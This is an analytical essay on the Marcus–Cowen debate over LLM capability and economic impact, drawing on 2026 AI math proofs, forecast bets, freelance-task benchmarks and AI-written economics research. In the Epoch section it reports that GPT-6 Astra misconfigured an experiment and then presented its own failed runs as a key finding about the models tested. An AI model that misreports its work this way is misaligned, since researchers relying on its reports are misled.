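The mathematical results of 2026 bear more directly on the "cutting and pasting" description. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

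The training data did not contain these proofs, because they did not exist yet. A computer checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, so text that only resembled a proof would have failed.

The model's guesses must already have been very good before the checker tested them, including where no earlier text showed how to proceed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 tokens, and hardly any of them prove anything. No checker could search through them all, so it is implausible that the checker was mainly responsible for the proofs.

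Every new proof, including those by human mathematicians, combines known lemmas and methods. If "recombining known text" covers this too, it is no reason to expect less from a model.

A better objection concerns where the central idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for originality, though they still had to turn a method into a complete proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since proved the result without any outside force, also with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

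The proofs refute the claim that the models can only rearrange their training text, but are much weaker evidence about how well the models do work whose results a program can't check.

### Whether these are still pure LLMs

Marcus replies that successes of this kind belong to systems he never doubted. In his 2025 defense of the "wall" essay, he says that his target was the "pure scaling of LLMs", and he counts the newer models as partly neurosymbolic. His example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rule-based program checked some of R1's answers during training.

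He had already made this exception in 2022. In Nautilus that year, he described two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, as hybrids. AlphaGo joined neural networks to a classical search through possible moves, and AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins. In his reply to Alexander that June, he also exempted language models "hybridized with symbolic systems". A chatbot that writes and runs a program fits that exception well, as does a model that works with a proof checker.

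R1 fits it badly. The rule-based program only grades answers during training, and people then use a neural network with no rules or logic added. If a grader in training were enough to make a network neurosymbolic, GPT-2 would be neurosymbolic too, because an exact formula computed the penalty for each of its wrong guesses.

The defense also narrows the prediction from deep learning to pure LLMs. Marcus's 2022 essay was about the limits of deep learning, which includes training a large network by reinforcement. Three years later, the claim was only about pure LLMs. He can take credit for saying early that more text and computing power would not suffice and that developers would need new techniques. But someone deciding in 2022 whether to bet on deep learning would have read the essay as a warning against it, and would have lost by heeding it. Marcus concedes that the essay "didn't anticipate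 how well a system like Deep Research might work".

The case for combining the two approaches doesn't depend on this defense. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program with no neural network that solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry in the ARC contest, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. This is good evidence that symbols help when computing power is scarce. It is weaker evidence that progress requires them, given GPT-6.2 Astra's score, though that model had far more computing power.

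In a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that AGI would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, without people deliberately adding the sort of symbolic system Marcus has in mind. This forecast separates the two views better than the word "neurosymbolic" does, because a model that learns to write its own programs would fit it, but one that depends on rules people have written into it would not. Nobody can score the forecast until people agree on what AGI is.

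### Easy questions, asked more than once

One commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested that if some class of problems stays hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark they keep failing. Kelly and colleagues at Google have since tried something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They collected 544 questions that are easy for people, building them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Their approach is roughly what Marcus and Davis did in 2020, but with more questions and a fixed way of scoring.

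The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, those five averaged 86 percent. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Both men can cite these figures in support of their views. The failures that once filled Marcus's articles have become rare in the best models, even on questions chosen to make them fail. Still, a person who was asked easy questions several times each, and got one in seven of them wrong at least once, would seem alarming. The lower figure needn't indicate a hidden defect, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get five answers in a row right about 86 percent of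 the time. An error rate that looks negligible in a demonstration can matter a lot to someone who relies on the model all day.

On November 13, Marcus (2026) repeated in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that LLMs are unreliable and that profits remain elusive. He acknowledged that "there is an argument that things are improving", but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is a much weaker claim about the technology than "zero qualitative change", since models could improve quickly and still disappoint investors.

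Three weeks earlier, Marcus's *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) had listed phishing, disinformation and a wave of hacks among the harms of generative AI. Some of these harms require software that works, but it need not work reliably, because an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

### The bets

Marcus has also made forecasts specific enough to score. On May 31, 2022, he responded to Elon Musk's statement that he expected AGI by 2029 with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000 that it would manage fewer than three. Within a week other people had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. There is therefore no bet, but the criteria can still be used to score the forecast. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system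 must do all three. The verdicts below apply his wording to what AI could do in late 2026.

| What AI would still be unable to do in 2029 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Unclear |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not met |
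| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not met as worded |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can verify | Probably met |

Current models can take in a whole novel and discuss it sensibly. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* already gave this criterion a 99 percent chance of being met before 2030. The film criterion is less certain because much of a plot may depend on a glance or an object in the background, and most of the models' mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* were visual. The cooking criterion requires a robot, and none can yet reliably make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

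Models write programs of 10,000 lines, but Marcus's criterion requires them to do so "reliably" and "bug-free", a standard few professional programmers could promise to meet. The evidence on proofs is good but incomplete. AI has produced checkable versions of several major new results, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which passed the proof checker Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026). But the criterion covers "any published proof", and some old papers rely on results that nobody has yet added to a proof checker's library.

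Two criteria are therefore probably met, and a fair judge might soon accept film as the third. Marcus would still narrowly win the bet today, but three years remain and he would be unwise to raise the stake. He did better against another of Musk's forecasts, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a scorecard of such forecasts, judged Musk's forecast mostly false.

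On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, but Metaculus forecasters put his chance at 17 percent in January 2025.

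The list drops the kitchen task and keeps the other four criteria in similar form. It adds writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to the video game task. The remaining three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. To win, Brundage needs AI to manage at least one of those three even if it manages the other seven, or two if the judges take "bug-free" literally.

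The Navier–Stokes proof is an obvious candidate for the Nobel-level discovery, if the judges accept mathematics as science and this result as "paradigm-shifting". They would also have to consider the cost, because the terms suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing per task. The proof took 10,000 agents running for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, so each agent-hour would have to cost less than about $1.14. The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide.

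## What paid work and published research show

Marcus and Cowen give different reasons why a model that does well on tests may still change little at work. Marcus thinks LLMs are too unreliable to do a job unsupervised, a flaw that a benchmark can hide by scoring many short questions separately. Cowen thinks people and institutions take years to make use of even a very good tool. If Marcus is right, the work that models finish should often contain serious mistakes, whereas on Cowen's view it can be excellent and still have small effects for a long time.

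### Why Cowen expects slow change

In the Marginal Revolution post where he declared o3 to be AGI, Cowen also wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se". He had given his reasons two months earlier, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (February 2025). One is what economists call cost disease. When an industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to industries that have not improved. Health care, education and government, which he expects to adopt AI slowly, already make up much of the American economy, and their share would grow as AI made other things cheaper.

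He also argues that speeding up one stage of a process makes the other stages matter more. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit would be how fast regulators approve them. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total only from ten years to 8.2.

This argument holds however capable the model is, so Cowen can call o3 AGI and still expect only half a percentage point of extra growth a year. It is weaker if AI also speeds up the slow stages, for example by finding patients for trials. The argument also means that disappointing growth figures can't be evidence against his opinion of the models, so testing that opinion requires examining the work the models do.

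The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a similar delay. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written soon after o3 came out, they point out that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. But they draw a different lesson about the AGI label, arguing that if no level of capability brings sudden effects, the news that a model has reached AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

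They also reject Cowen's "I know it when I see it" standard. They suspect that people who disagreed about o3 had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly by the kind of work. For example, an improved o3 might play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. Such a model might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs.

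Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument for anyone planning a budget, and Cowen's belief that AGI is not a great social event supports it. Cowen could answer that he uses the term "AGI" to get people who underrate the models to try them. Telling people to try a model on their own work would serve that reasonable aim just as well, without an argument about definitions.

### Freelance projects

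*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that human professionals have already completed, most of them for paying clients. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They removed work that involves physical labor, contact with the client or a long wait for results, and then bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields including architecture, video and game development. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

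An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a majority think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent. Many of the agents' failures were crude, including corrupted files, a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

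The success rate has since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same source lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent.

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
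|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A better setup explains part of the rise. In July each agent had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized its drafts as a demanding client would. The gains are still real, since an employer would also use the best setup available, but they are weaker evidence about the model alone.

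Fable 5.2 still fails on 59 percent of projects, which limits its value. Suppose an attempt costs $150, the Center for AI Safety's spending limit for Fable 5 in July, and a client whose attempt fails hires the freelancer anyway. With a 41.3 percent chance of success, trying the AI first saves money only if the freelancer would charge more than about $363, even before the cost of checking the result. Most of the 240 projects were cheaper than that. At an 80 percent chance of success, the threshold would be $188, below the median price. Marcus could argue that an agent this unreliable is a poor replacement for a freelancer on most of these jobs, and Cowen could reply that the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months and that another doubling would reverse the calculation.

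The research group Epoch AI has tried the models on its own work, and its results may help explain why the economic effects are slow to arrive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch's standard in November.

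Cowen's explanation doesn't fit this case well. Epoch studies AI and is willing to adopt it, so its main obstacle is the quality of the models' work. When Fable 5.1 became able to make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, Epoch partly automated that step. A hospital might have taken years to do the same, and Cowen's explanation would matter more there.

The mistakes have also changed in kind. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI and says its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra's misread experiment is a good example. A reader can look up a suspicious citation, but has to know how such experiments go wrong to notice that a finding comes from a badly chosen setting.

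### Economics papers

Cowen based his praise for Deep Research on his own reading of its papers. Larger studies of AI's work in economics now exist, and he has posted several of them. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist on two searches for errors. In one, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 papers from APE, a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write papers on economic policy. The verifier found errors in every paper. In 842 of them it found severe errors, and some of these errors invalidated the main result.

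In the other, The Economist worked with Refine, a company whose AI software checks research. They checked 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026, and found that one in ten had at least one grave error.

The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI economists are eight times as careless as human ones. An AI verifier checked the APE papers, whereas a human reviewer also looked over the journal papers for serious errors and could discard false alarms. "Severe" and "grave" may not mean the same thing. The journal papers had also passed refereeing, which removes many bad papers and improves others, so they represent the best human work rather than the typical. Several of the top five journals had begun experimenting with Refine by March, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI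 currently helping economic research?* (2026). Some authors may therefore have already corrected the errors that Refine is good at finding. A fair comparison would put unpublished human and AI papers through the same check, without telling the checker which were which.

AI verifiers can be too strict or too lenient. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers, and concludes that many of them were the AI's own mistakes. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge was too lenient, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.3 percent. The true number of APE papers with severe errors could therefore be lower or higher than the 842 in 1,000 that were flagged. But even if half of those were false alarms, 421 would contain a severe error, enough to support Marcus's warning against trusting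 such papers unchecked.

The Economist also describes a study that fits Marcus's view that models do worse far from their training data. Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute had an AI referee grade 981 papers written by AI and 41 written by humans. The AI papers scored higher in fields with a lot of existing research, while the human papers scored equally well whatever the size of the literature. This is modest support, because the study included only 41 human papers and relied on an AI referee.

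Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues got a result more favorable to Cowen when they had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the AI's results differed from the published ones, the fault lay with the AI about as often as with the humans. With better models, it lay more often with the humans.

In April, Cowen posted a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI reviewers ranked empirical work by AI agents above work by human researchers. He commented in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) that one could take this to mean that the AIs hallucinate less. That seems too strong, because all three reviewers were AI models and two of them were ranking their own work among the rest. The third, Google's Gemini, produced the same ranking, so bias toward a model's own work can't fully explain the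 result. But all three might favor the way AI models write.

AI also reviews papers, with mixed results. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, gave several models four published theory papers that he knew contained errors. None located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). But King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be right, since a review can be thorough and helpful and still miss a faulty step in a proof. Toda thinks that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review.

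The best evidence for Cowen in his own field comes from using LLMs to check and extend published research, a job too tedious for people to do at scale. Economists often publish a replication package, the data and code behind an article. In *Merging LLMs and economics research*, Cowen (2026) posted the abstract of a paper by Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, who built a workflow in which an LLM reruns the code in a package, looks for faster methods and extends the analysis. They applied it to 4,452 packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496, and developed a new extension for 923.

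Anyone can confirm that a calculation is faster by running both programs. The other results take more judgment to assess. A discrepancy may be trivial or may overturn a conclusion, and someone who knows the subject has to decide whether an extension was worth making. Still, an assistant that finds 923 candidate extensions is useful even if an economist rejects most of them.

Cowen commented that at some point, in some cases, "the paper will just fade" into the background. This could take a while by his own argument about slow institutions, because universities hire and promote economists largely on the papers they publish.

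### More output and more growth

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At the upper figure, programmers do more than twice as much coding per release. Cowen could blame the stages that AI has not sped up, such as deciding what to build. Marcus could say that much of the new code is poor or exists to repair other AI-written code. These totals fit either explanation. The download figures weaken the case for fast growth, because a program that nobody uses adds little to the economy, however good its code is.

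One can therefore doubt that AI will bring much growth without doubting what the models can do. The best-known doubter about growth is the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Marcus lists among his fellow skeptics. Acemoglu won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and The Economist criticized his work on both AI and institutions in August 2026 (Mindel, *Extraordinary Machine*, 2026). In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over within ten years by the average saving on those tasks. He estimates the share at about 4.6 percent and the saving at about 14.4 percent, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade.

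This calculation doesn't depend on whether a model understands anything. Its main weakness is that the inputs come from studies of much earlier AI. Doubling both numbers would quadruple the gain, but only to about 2.6 percent over ten years. The formula produces explosive growth only if one assumes that AI takes over a large part of all work and does it far more cheaply.

The extra half a percentage point of annual growth that Cowen expects would add about 5 percent to output over a decade, several times what Acemoglu expects. An economy growing at 10 percent a year, the kind of acceleration that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, would expand by about 160 percent in the same time. Although Cowen thinks AGI has already arrived, his view on growth is much closer to Acemoglu's than to that of anyone who expects 10 percent a year.
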